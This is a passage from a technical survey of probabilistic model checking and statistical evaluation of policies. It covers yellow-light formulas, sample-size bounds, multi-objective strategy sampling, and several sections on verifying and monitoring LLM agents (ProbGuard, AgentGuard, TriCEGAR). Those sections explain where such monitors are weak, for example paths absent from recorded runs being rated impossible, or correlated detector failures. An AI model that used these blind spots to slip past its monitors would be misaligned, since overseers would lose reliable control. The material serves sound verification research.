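A formula can be true of a policy that does the opposite of what its author wanted. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, write a traffic rule for yellow lights roughly as

G ((yellow light ahead ∧ stop line ahead) ⇒ F≤100 stopped),

where 100 steps are 10 seconds. In words, whenever a yellow light and a stop line are ahead, the car must be stationary at some point in the next 10 seconds. But a car that drives straight through and joins a queue eight seconds later also satisfies this formula. A model checker could report a probability of 1 for a policy that never stops at a yellow light.

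In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) calls translating ambiguous requirements into precise ones a major barrier to using formal methods, and notes that language models have become quite good at it. Delgrange proposes having a language model write both the requirements and a PRISM model of unfamiliar surroundings. A model checker can find contradictions between the two, but it will miss a hazard, such as forklifts, that the language model left out of both.

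A more practical safeguard is to test a formula before relying on it. People can apply it to recorded runs they have already judged good or bad, and they can use an achievability query to look for absurd policies that satisfy it. For the yellow light, the query would check whether some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and still crosses the line on yellow with probability at least 0.9. If one does, the formula needs rewriting. Similarly, if some policy meets every safety requirement on a list but almost never reaches the goal, the list needs a requirement to reach the goal.

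### Agents whose states are texts

An agent based on a language model reads a task, calls tools such as a web search, and uses the results to choose its next action. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) models such an agent as an MDP in which the state is the whole interaction so far and an action is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token replies, so a model checker cannot list all the states. Gross and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the language model only the current state of a small MDP, without any history.

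Exact methods can still provide information about a single reply. Spieker et al. (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, build a Markov chain for each input, whose states are the text generated so far. The text only gets longer, so the chain has no loops, and one backward pass computes the probability of an unwanted output. To keep the chain small, they leave out some possible continuations. If the continuations they keep contribute 0.02 to the probability of a banned word, and those they leave out have a total probability of 0.01, the true probability is between 0.02 and 0.03. Each result covers one input, so they summarise the results for many inputs in a curve.

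For agents that use tools, several recent systems learn a small model from recorded runs and check that model instead. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a model, whose states might record task progress and the tools used so far, with labels such as *authenticated* or *budget_exceeded*.

In AgentGuard, the developer defines the states by hand, and each tool is an action. For an agent that repairs software, the states include "understand the bug" and "try to fix the bug". AgentGuard counts how often each action leads from one state to another, turns the counts into probabilities and passes the resulting MDP to Storm.

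*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of states. It learns a decision tree that groups situations by which tool the agent tends to use next, using questions such as whether the agent has written any files yet. It is meant to split groups that turn out to be too coarse, but the prototype can't do this yet. In a test on an agent that reads and writes files, the prototype gave many false alarms about unusual proportions of reading and writing, probably because some groups were too broad. *ATLAS* (2026) instead uses a language model to help define the states.

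ProbGuard learns a Markov chain rather than an MDP, so the model describes the agent's own behaviour and leaves no choices open. Before each step, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe. If the probability is too low, it stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. In tests on simulated household tasks, warnings reduced the share of unsafe runs from 40.6% to 14.1% and the share of completed tasks from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of tasks.

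### What a model learned from runs can guarantee

These results suggest that a learned model can usefully warn of problems, but its guarantees are much weaker than those for a known MDP. Koohestani says the method cannot prove anything about paths the agent hasn't taken. In TriCEGAR, a transition that never occurred in the recorded runs has probability 0. If something dangerous happens in 1% of runs, 30 recorded runs have a 74% chance of missing it, and the model checker would then report it as impossible.

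ProbGuard reduces this problem by adding one imaginary observation to each transition that its developers consider possible. It also includes a formula for the number of runs needed to get within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence. That number ranges from 185 to about 100,000, depending on the task and the version of the guarantee. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task, so they don't claim the guarantee for their experiments.

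Even with enough runs, the guarantee wouldn't cover errors from a poor choice of states. The chain assumes that the next step depends only on the current state, but a language model may react to something it read 20 steps earlier. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests this assumption by comparing the chain with one in which the next step also depends on the previous state. In 15 sets of artificial runs where the previous state did matter, the test rejected the simple chain every time, while a check based only on how long successful runs took never rejected it. The test has not yet been tried on the raw logs of real coding agents.

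The queries can also be misleading. TriCEGAR computes the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools. Both figures describe the best case, although Koohestani and colleagues say they can serve as "conservative risk indicators". Suppose a repair agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. If the first choice leads to a fix with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, the highest probability of success is 0.6, but the agent's actual probability of success is 0.75 · 0.2 + 0.25 · 0.6 = 0.3. To get 0.3, the developer has to fix the policy at the recorded frequencies and check the induced Markov chain.

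None of these systems appears to use multi-objective queries, although a learned MDP would allow them. For example, a developer might want to know which combinations of success and cost the agent could achieve by choosing tools differently. The answer could be badly wrong, because the recorded agent based its choices on information that the model leaves out. Suppose the agent skips the tests only for trivial changes, which work 90% of the time. If the states don't record whether a change is trivial, the model predicts that any change made without testing will work 90% of the time. A query for high success at low cost may then produce a policy that never runs the tests. The developer would have to try the new policy and add its runs to the data before trusting the result.

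Another approach is to model the safeguards around the agent instead of the agent itself. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute an upper bound on the probability that an agent breaks a security rule when the components that enforce the rule sometimes fail. Suppose private data leaks only if a detector and a redaction tool both miss it, and each misses 2% of cases. If their mistakes were independent, the probability of a leak would be 0.04%, but if both fail on the same documents, it is 2%. The method makes no assumption about how the mistakes are related, so its bound must allow for the second case. The bound still depends on the 2% miss rates being accurate for the documents the agent will handle.

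## How statistical evaluation compares

An operator can also estimate a collision probability without a model, by running the trained policy many times and counting the collisions. This method, called statistical model checking, uses sampled runs to estimate the probability that a property holds, with a stated confidence and error. Runs in the real building include the forklifts even if nobody thought to model them.

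### One set of runs for every property

For a fixed policy, each run starts from the same initial state and continues until it is clear which properties hold. After k runs, the estimated probability of each property is the share of runs in which it held. The same runs can be used for all the properties. They also show how often the properties held together, which the separate probabilities don't determine.

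Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off an estimate is likely to be. If the true probability is p and the observed share is p̂, then

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2kε²).

To keep this at or below δ, the operator needs k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), the operator needs 18,445 runs. The 95% confidence means that if many operators repeated the whole experiment, at least 95% of them would get an estimate within 0.01 of the true value.

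The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a model with a billion states needs no more runs than one with ten. But reducing the error to 0.001 takes 100 times as many runs, about 1.84 million.

With ten properties, ten estimates can go wrong. If each does so with probability 5%, the probability that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the properties, so each estimate may be wrong with probability only 0.5%. This raises the number of runs from 18,445 to 29,958, or by 62%. For 100 properties it would be 41,471. (The Šidák correction is slightly less strict, but it requires independent estimates, and estimates from the same runs are not independent.)

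Hoeffding's inequality also requires more runs than necessary. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the number of ones and contains every value of p for which the observed count would not be unusually high or low. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues calculate in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) that this interval needs at most 9,701 runs for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. They recommend it over Hoeffding's inequality for estimating probabilities.

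### What the runs require

To evaluate a policy statistically, the operator needs a simulator or the real system, a way to reset it, and independent runs. The policy can be almost anything that chooses actions. A recurrent network or a language model with a long history is no harder to evaluate this way than a small memoryless network, but it can make the induced Markov chain needed for model checking far too large to build.

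Independent runs are easy to get in a simulator by using fresh random numbers for each run, but harder to get with a real robot. Forty deliveries on one quiet morning are weak evidence of how the robot will perform on a busy afternoon, because the same empty corridors made all forty easy. The test conditions also have to resemble those in which the robot will work.

The other obstacle is time, since 18,445 deliveries at ten minutes each would take one robot 128 days without a break. Most operators will therefore use a simulator, but a simulator is a model too, so it can also leave out the forklifts.

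Properties without a time limit cause a further problem, because every run has to stop. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 otherwise, but any finite series of tails is consistent with both cases. Knowing a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities solves the problem in principle, though giving the property a deadline is usually simpler.

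### Rare failures

An error of 0.01 is too large for checking that the robot collides in at most 1 run in 10,000. The operator can instead test whether the robot completes a long series of runs without a collision. If the collision probability were ε or more, N runs would all be free of collisions with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.0001, this bound falls to 5% at N = 29,956, so after that many runs without a collision, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the collision probability is below 1 in 10,000.

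A simpler formula, N ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε, gives almost the same result. At 95% confidence, it is about 3 divided by the limit. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026), a paper on simplified physical models, uses the formula to get roughly 3,000 samples for a limit of 1 in 1,000. *SMC-ES* (2026) applies the same kind of guarantee to control policies. Its check either returns examples of failures or shows, with a chosen confidence, that failures are rarer than a chosen limit.

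To pass such a test reliably, a policy has to be much safer than the requirement. A policy that collides in 1 run in 20,000 meets the requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 runs without a collision. For a 90% chance, its collision rate would have to be about 1 in 284,000. An operator can allow one collision by planning a longer test of about 47,400 runs, but deciding this only after seeing the collision would invalidate the guarantee.

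Exact model checking has a clear advantage over sampling when failures are rare. For the platelet stock in an earlier section, Storm computed that the lowest probability of running out that any policy can achieve is 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰. Showing by sampling that a policy's probability is no higher would take about 9.5 billion runs, all without a shortage. Marzari and colleagues verify policies for the same basic reason, that tests alone cannot rule out rare unsafe behaviour. But a probability this small is meaningful only if the model includes everything that could go wrong at least that often, which few models of a blood bank do.

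### Intervals that are wrong too often

A statistical method is sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as it promises. The interval in most introductory textbooks is not. It takes the observed share p̂ and adds and subtracts

1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k).

Suppose a robot collides in 1 run in 1,000, and the operator observes 1,000 runs. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains a collision. Then p̂ is 0, the interval has no width, and the operator concludes with "95% confidence" that the robot never collides.

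Budde and colleagues looked up which methods 11 statistical model checkers use by default. Of the eight that can estimate a probability from a given number of runs, five used a sound method. Of the ten that can choose the number of runs themselves, only two did. PRISM's default method was unsound in both cases. (Budde and colleagues added sound methods to their own tool, MODES.)

Tools that choose the number of runs often compute a confidence interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This is unsound, even with Clopper–Pearson intervals. These intervals are narrower when the observed share is close to 0 or 1, so a lucky series of runs without a collision makes the tool more likely to stop when its estimate of the collision probability is too low. One remedy is to calculate the number of runs in advance for the worst case, as MODES does.

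An operator can easily make the same mistake by hand. If the first 1,000 runs narrowly miss a requirement, the operator may add another 1,000, then another, and stop once the interval meets it. Kueffner and colleagues recommend confidence sequences for this situation. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every run, with 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct, so the operator can stop at any time.

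If the aim is only to decide whether a probability is above or below a threshold, the sequential probability ratio test can also stop early without losing its guarantee. It compares how well the results so far fit two probabilities, one slightly below the threshold and one slightly above it, and stops when one fits clearly better. If the true probability lies between the two, the test may give either answer.

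### Expected values are harder to estimate

A few extreme runs can determine an expected value. Suppose one run in 1,000 uses 1,000 units of energy and the others use none, so the expected use is 1 unit. A sample of 500 runs has a 61% chance of including no high-energy run, in which case the textbook confidence interval contains only 0. Budde and colleagues found that, on a model with this problem, the textbook interval with a nominal confidence of 95% contained the true value only 39% of the time.

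Ordinary models are less extreme. Budde and colleagues tested 44 combinations of models and reward properties, repeating each 1,000-run experiment 5,000 times. The textbook 95% confidence interval contained the true value significantly less often than 95% of the time on 10 of the 44 combinations, and 90.8% of the time in the worst case. Stopping when the interval looked narrow enough gave worse results, falling short of 95% on 16 combinations, with a worst case of 72.3%.

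A sound interval needs an upper limit on what a single run can use, such as the capacity of the battery. Given such a limit, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of results can be from the true one. With 18,445 runs and 95% confidence, the two differ by at most 1 percentage point at every threshold. For a lower bound on the expected value, the operator replaces the largest 1% of the results with 0. For an upper bound, they replace the smallest 1% with the battery's capacity.

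If every run used 50 units and the battery holds 1,000, this gives an interval from 49.5 to 59.5. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval twice as wide, from 40 to 60. Most of the narrower interval lies above the average because the runs can't rule out a rare delivery that uses far more energy.

Without an upper limit on energy use per run, this method gives only a lower bound on the expected energy use. That bound can show that a robot's expected use exceeds its limit, but it cannot show that the use stays within the limit. A deadline again helps by capping the use per run, since a run of at most 200 steps can use at most 200 times the highest use per step.

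### Why sampling policies is harder

So far the policy has been fixed. To find out which combinations of properties are achievable, the operator has to compare policies, and each one needs its own runs. There are usually far too many policies to try. A model with 20 states and three actions in each state has about 3.5 billion deterministic memoryless policies.

Picking the policy with the best test result also introduces a bias. Suppose 1,000 policies all collide in 2% of runs, and the operator tests each with 100 runs. About 133 of them will have no collisions. If the operator selects one of these and reports its test result, the policy will appear collision-free, though it is no safer than the rest. To avoid this, the operator can test the selected policy again with fresh runs or divide the permitted error among all 1,000 policies from the start.

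D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, present what they describe as the first statistical method for approximating a Pareto front with several equally important objectives. Its memory use does not grow with the number of states. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random 32-bit integer to represent a policy.
2. Simulate runs under this policy. In each state, combine the integer with a description of the state and put both through a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random. Divide that number by the number of available actions and use the remainder to pick one. If the hash is 17 and there are three actions, the remainder is 2, so the policy takes the third action (a remainder of 0 would mean the first).
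3. Estimate each objective from these runs and compute a confidence interval for it. Together the intervals form a box, a rectangle if there are two objectives.
4. Repeat this for many integers, dividing the permitted error among all policies and objectives so that all the boxes are correct at once with the chosen confidence.
5. Take the most pessimistic corner of each box. The convex hull of these corners, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all, consists of combinations that are achievable with the chosen confidence.

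The hash function always gives the same result for the same integer and state, so the policy is deterministic without the program storing its choices. One extra bit per objective records which targets the run has already visited, for the reason given in the earlier example of the shelf and the exit. The convex hull in the last step is valid because a policy can choose at random between two others at the start of a run.

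In the three-action example, suppose the sample includes all three actions, and the operator wants all six estimates to be within 0.01 of the true values with 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes 27,404 runs per action. If the estimates happen to equal the true values, the pessimistic corners are (0.59, 0), (0, 0.79) and (0.49, 0.49). The thresholds 0.4 and 0.4 are inside the hull, so they are achievable with 95% confidence. The thresholds 0.55 and 0.25 are also achievable, but they lie exactly on the true front and outside the hull, which reaches only 0.196 for P2 when P1 is 0.55.

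### Why a finite sample cannot rule anything out

Now suppose the sample contains a1 and a2 but not a3. The hull no longer includes (0.4, 0.4), and even mixing the most optimistic corners of the two boxes, (0.61, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.81), does not reach it. Concluding that these thresholds are unachievable would be wrong, because a3 meets both.

With only three actions, a few more samples would almost certainly include a3. But if a good policy has to choose correctly among three actions in each of 20 states, a sample of 10,000 policies has about a 1 in 350,000 chance of containing it. The operator would see 10,000 mediocre policies and have no sign that a much better one exists.

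D'Argenio and colleagues point out that knowing the probability of drawing an optimal policy would help, but that finding it "essentially solves the multi-objective model checking problem already". The certificates described earlier use a number for each state to rule out every policy at once, but a sampler that treats the system as a black box doesn't have these numbers.

One version of the method runs indefinitely and gives each new batch of policies a smaller share of the permitted error. With a total of 10% and a factor of one half, the first batch gets 5%, the second 2.5%, and so on. If it eventually draws every deterministic policy, the optimistic corners will enclose the true front. But the operator can't tell when this has happened, so the outer limit is of no use at any given moment.

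When the number of runs is limited, D'Argenio and colleagues first use short tests to select promising policies, then evaluate those policies with fresh runs. One version adapts the weighted-sum method from exact model checking. Another drops policies that look worse than some other policy on every objective and replaces them with new random ones. The second version did best on 28 of the 37 instances with a clear winner. Starting with 3,333 policies and about 30 runs each usually worked better than starting with 100 policies and 1,000 runs each, even though it measured each policy less precisely.

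The guarantee does not require random candidates. An operator could train ten networks with different reward weights and evaluate each with fresh runs. For two properties and an error of 0.01, this takes 33,424 runs per network. The hull of the networks' pessimistic corners is then achievable with 95% confidence, and it will probably extend further than a hull from random policies.

### Forty benchmark instances

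D'Argenio and colleagues compared their sampling method with exact tools on 40 instances of 15 models, giving the exact tools an hour and sampling ten minutes. They scored each sampled front by the factor by which its worst point misses the true front, where 1 is a perfect match. For an objective such as energy use, a factor of 7 could mean guaranteeing 70 units when 10 are possible.

| Model | Objectives | States | Exact checking | Sampling | Factor |
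|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling of tasks | 2 | 10.7 million | 15 min | 6 to 13 s | 7.3 to 18.7 |
| Submarine looking for treasure | 2 | 532,000 | 3.8 min | 2 to 22 s | 1.35 to 1.71 |
| Carrying breakable bottles | 3 | 40.6 million | over 1 hour | 10 to 28 s | 43.5 to 117 |
| Fruit tree | 6 | 317 | over 1 hour | 10 s to 8.4 min | 1.00 to 1.42 |
| Gathering resources | 2 | 3,460 | 0.1 s | over 10 min | none |

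(The ranges cover 54 combinations of settings. For the two models that exact checking didn't finish, the true front is known from how the model works.)

The first row shows why running times alone are misleading. Sampling was at least about 70 times as fast, but the front it found was off by a factor of at least 7. An operator who mistook it for the true front could give up on requirements that are easy to meet.

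Random policies do badly in the bottles example. A person carries bottles from one place to another, and each step taken with more than one bottle has a 10% chance of breaking one. Always carrying a single bottle is one of the best policies, but a random policy is very unlikely to make that choice in every state.

The fruit tree is the opposite case. The policy turns left or right at each branch and ends at a leaf, where the fruit provides six nutrients in different amounts. A tree with seven levels of branches has only 128 leaves, so a few thousand random policies visit nearly all of them. Computing the whole front exactly is hard because it has many corners in six dimensions. But the model has only 317 states, so a linear program should decide very quickly whether one particular list of six thresholds is achievable.

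Exact checking ran out of time on 12 of the 40 instances, the largest of which had an estimated 2.7 billion states. Sampling found a front for all 12 with at least some settings. On nine other instances, the factor was infinite with every setting because the best possible value of a cost was 0 and the sampled front guaranteed only a positive one, and no finite factor can scale 0 to a positive number. The rest of the front may still be good, because the factor reflects only the worst point. D'Argenio and colleagues also found that fronts for the same model could differ noticeably when sampling was repeated with different random numbers, so one run may not be enough.

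### Learning the probabilities instead

Sampling can give upper bounds that hold for all policies if the operator uses it to estimate the model rather than to compare policies. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes the general procedure. The operator takes every action in every relevant state many times, counts how often each next state follows, and computes a confidence interval for each transition probability. The result is an interval MDP, which a model checker can solve for lower and upper bounds.

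These bounds cover every policy, including untried ones. In the three-action example, suppose the operator knows that the only actions are a1, a2 and a3, and knows which targets each can reach. After 27,404 tries of each action, the optimistic corners are (0.61, 0), (0, 0.81) and (0.51, 0.51), again taking the estimates to equal the true values. With 95% confidence, no policy lies beyond the hull of these corners, which rules out thresholds of 0.6 and 0.6. Thresholds of 0.55 and 0.3 are still undecided, because the hull allows P2 to be as high as 0.306 when P1 is 0.55. Halving the error would rule them out but requires 109,613 tries per action.

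The memory and samples required again depend on the number of states, because the program has to store the model and collect enough samples of every action that could matter. If a 5% chance of error is split evenly across 1,000 transition probabilities, Hoeffding's inequality requires 52,984 samples of each action to estimate each probability to within 0.01. Even then, small errors can add up over a long run. The operator also has to know which transitions are possible, or at least a lower limit on their probabilities.

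This approach became practical only recently. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) reports that an earlier algorithm could need longer than the age of the universe for a Markov chain with 12 states, while its own algorithm often gave reasonably precise bounds within minutes. Meggendorfer and colleagues used better statistics to reduce the number of samples by up to a factor of 100, and mention earlier work that applies the approach to several objectives.

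Kueffner and colleagues found a mistake in most of the published versions. These repeatedly collect samples and compute bounds until the bounds are narrow enough, but they use the full permitted error each time. This is the same fault as stopping when an interval looks narrow enough, and it invalidates the proofs. The method of Ashok and colleagues avoids the mistake in principle, but its original program had a bug in this step. Using confidence sequences, Kueffner and colleagues needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than a corrected version of that program.

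### Choosing and combining methods

| | Exact model checking | Sampling runs of one policy | Sampling many policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A finite model with its probabilities | A simulator or the real system, and independent runs | The same, with the ability to run any candidate policy |
| What it guarantees | The right answer for the model, if the tool is sound | An error bound at a stated confidence | Achievable combinations at a stated confidence |
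| Rare failures | Computes tiny probabilities directly | About 3/p runs without a failure to show a rate below p, at 95% confidence | More than that for each policy, because the policies share the permitted error |
| Can it show that a combination is unachievable? | Yes | No | No, unless it learns the model's probabilities |
| More states | Needs more memory and time, often prohibitively | No more runs, though each may take longer | No more memory, but good policies may be harder to find |
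| More objectives | One more constraint per threshold, but the whole front can take exponentially longer | Slightly more runs | Slightly more runs per policy, but more policies to cover the front |

These methods can work together because they fail for different reasons. In two earlier examples, Chakraborty and colleagues used a sampling-based planner to suggest controllers and Storm to verify them, and Su and colleagues optimised their driving switch in an MDP and then tested it in simulation.

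Verification can also combine proof and statistics. *ScenicProver* (2025) verifies systems with learned components by giving each part a contract, which states what the part guarantees under which assumptions. If a proof shows that a part always satisfies its contract, the probability of satisfying it is 1 and no sampling is necessary. For other parts, *ScenicProver* checks sampled runs and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound on that probability. This approach suits a robot whose emergency brake follows simple rules while its camera relies on a neural network.

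For conflicting requirements, it is probably most useful to compute the front exactly on a model of manageable size and estimate the trained policy's values from runs of the real system. If the policy's box lies well inside the front, there may be a better policy worth training. If the box lies entirely beyond the front, the model must be wrong, at the stated confidence. Suppose the three-action example models a real system, and 21,911 runs of that system give estimates of 0.55 for P1 and 0.35 for P2, each within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Even the lowest values in the box, (0.54, 0.34), are impossible in the model, where a policy that reaches P1 with probability 0.54 can reach P2 with probability at most 0.3. The operator should then correct the model before using it to call any other combination unachievable.
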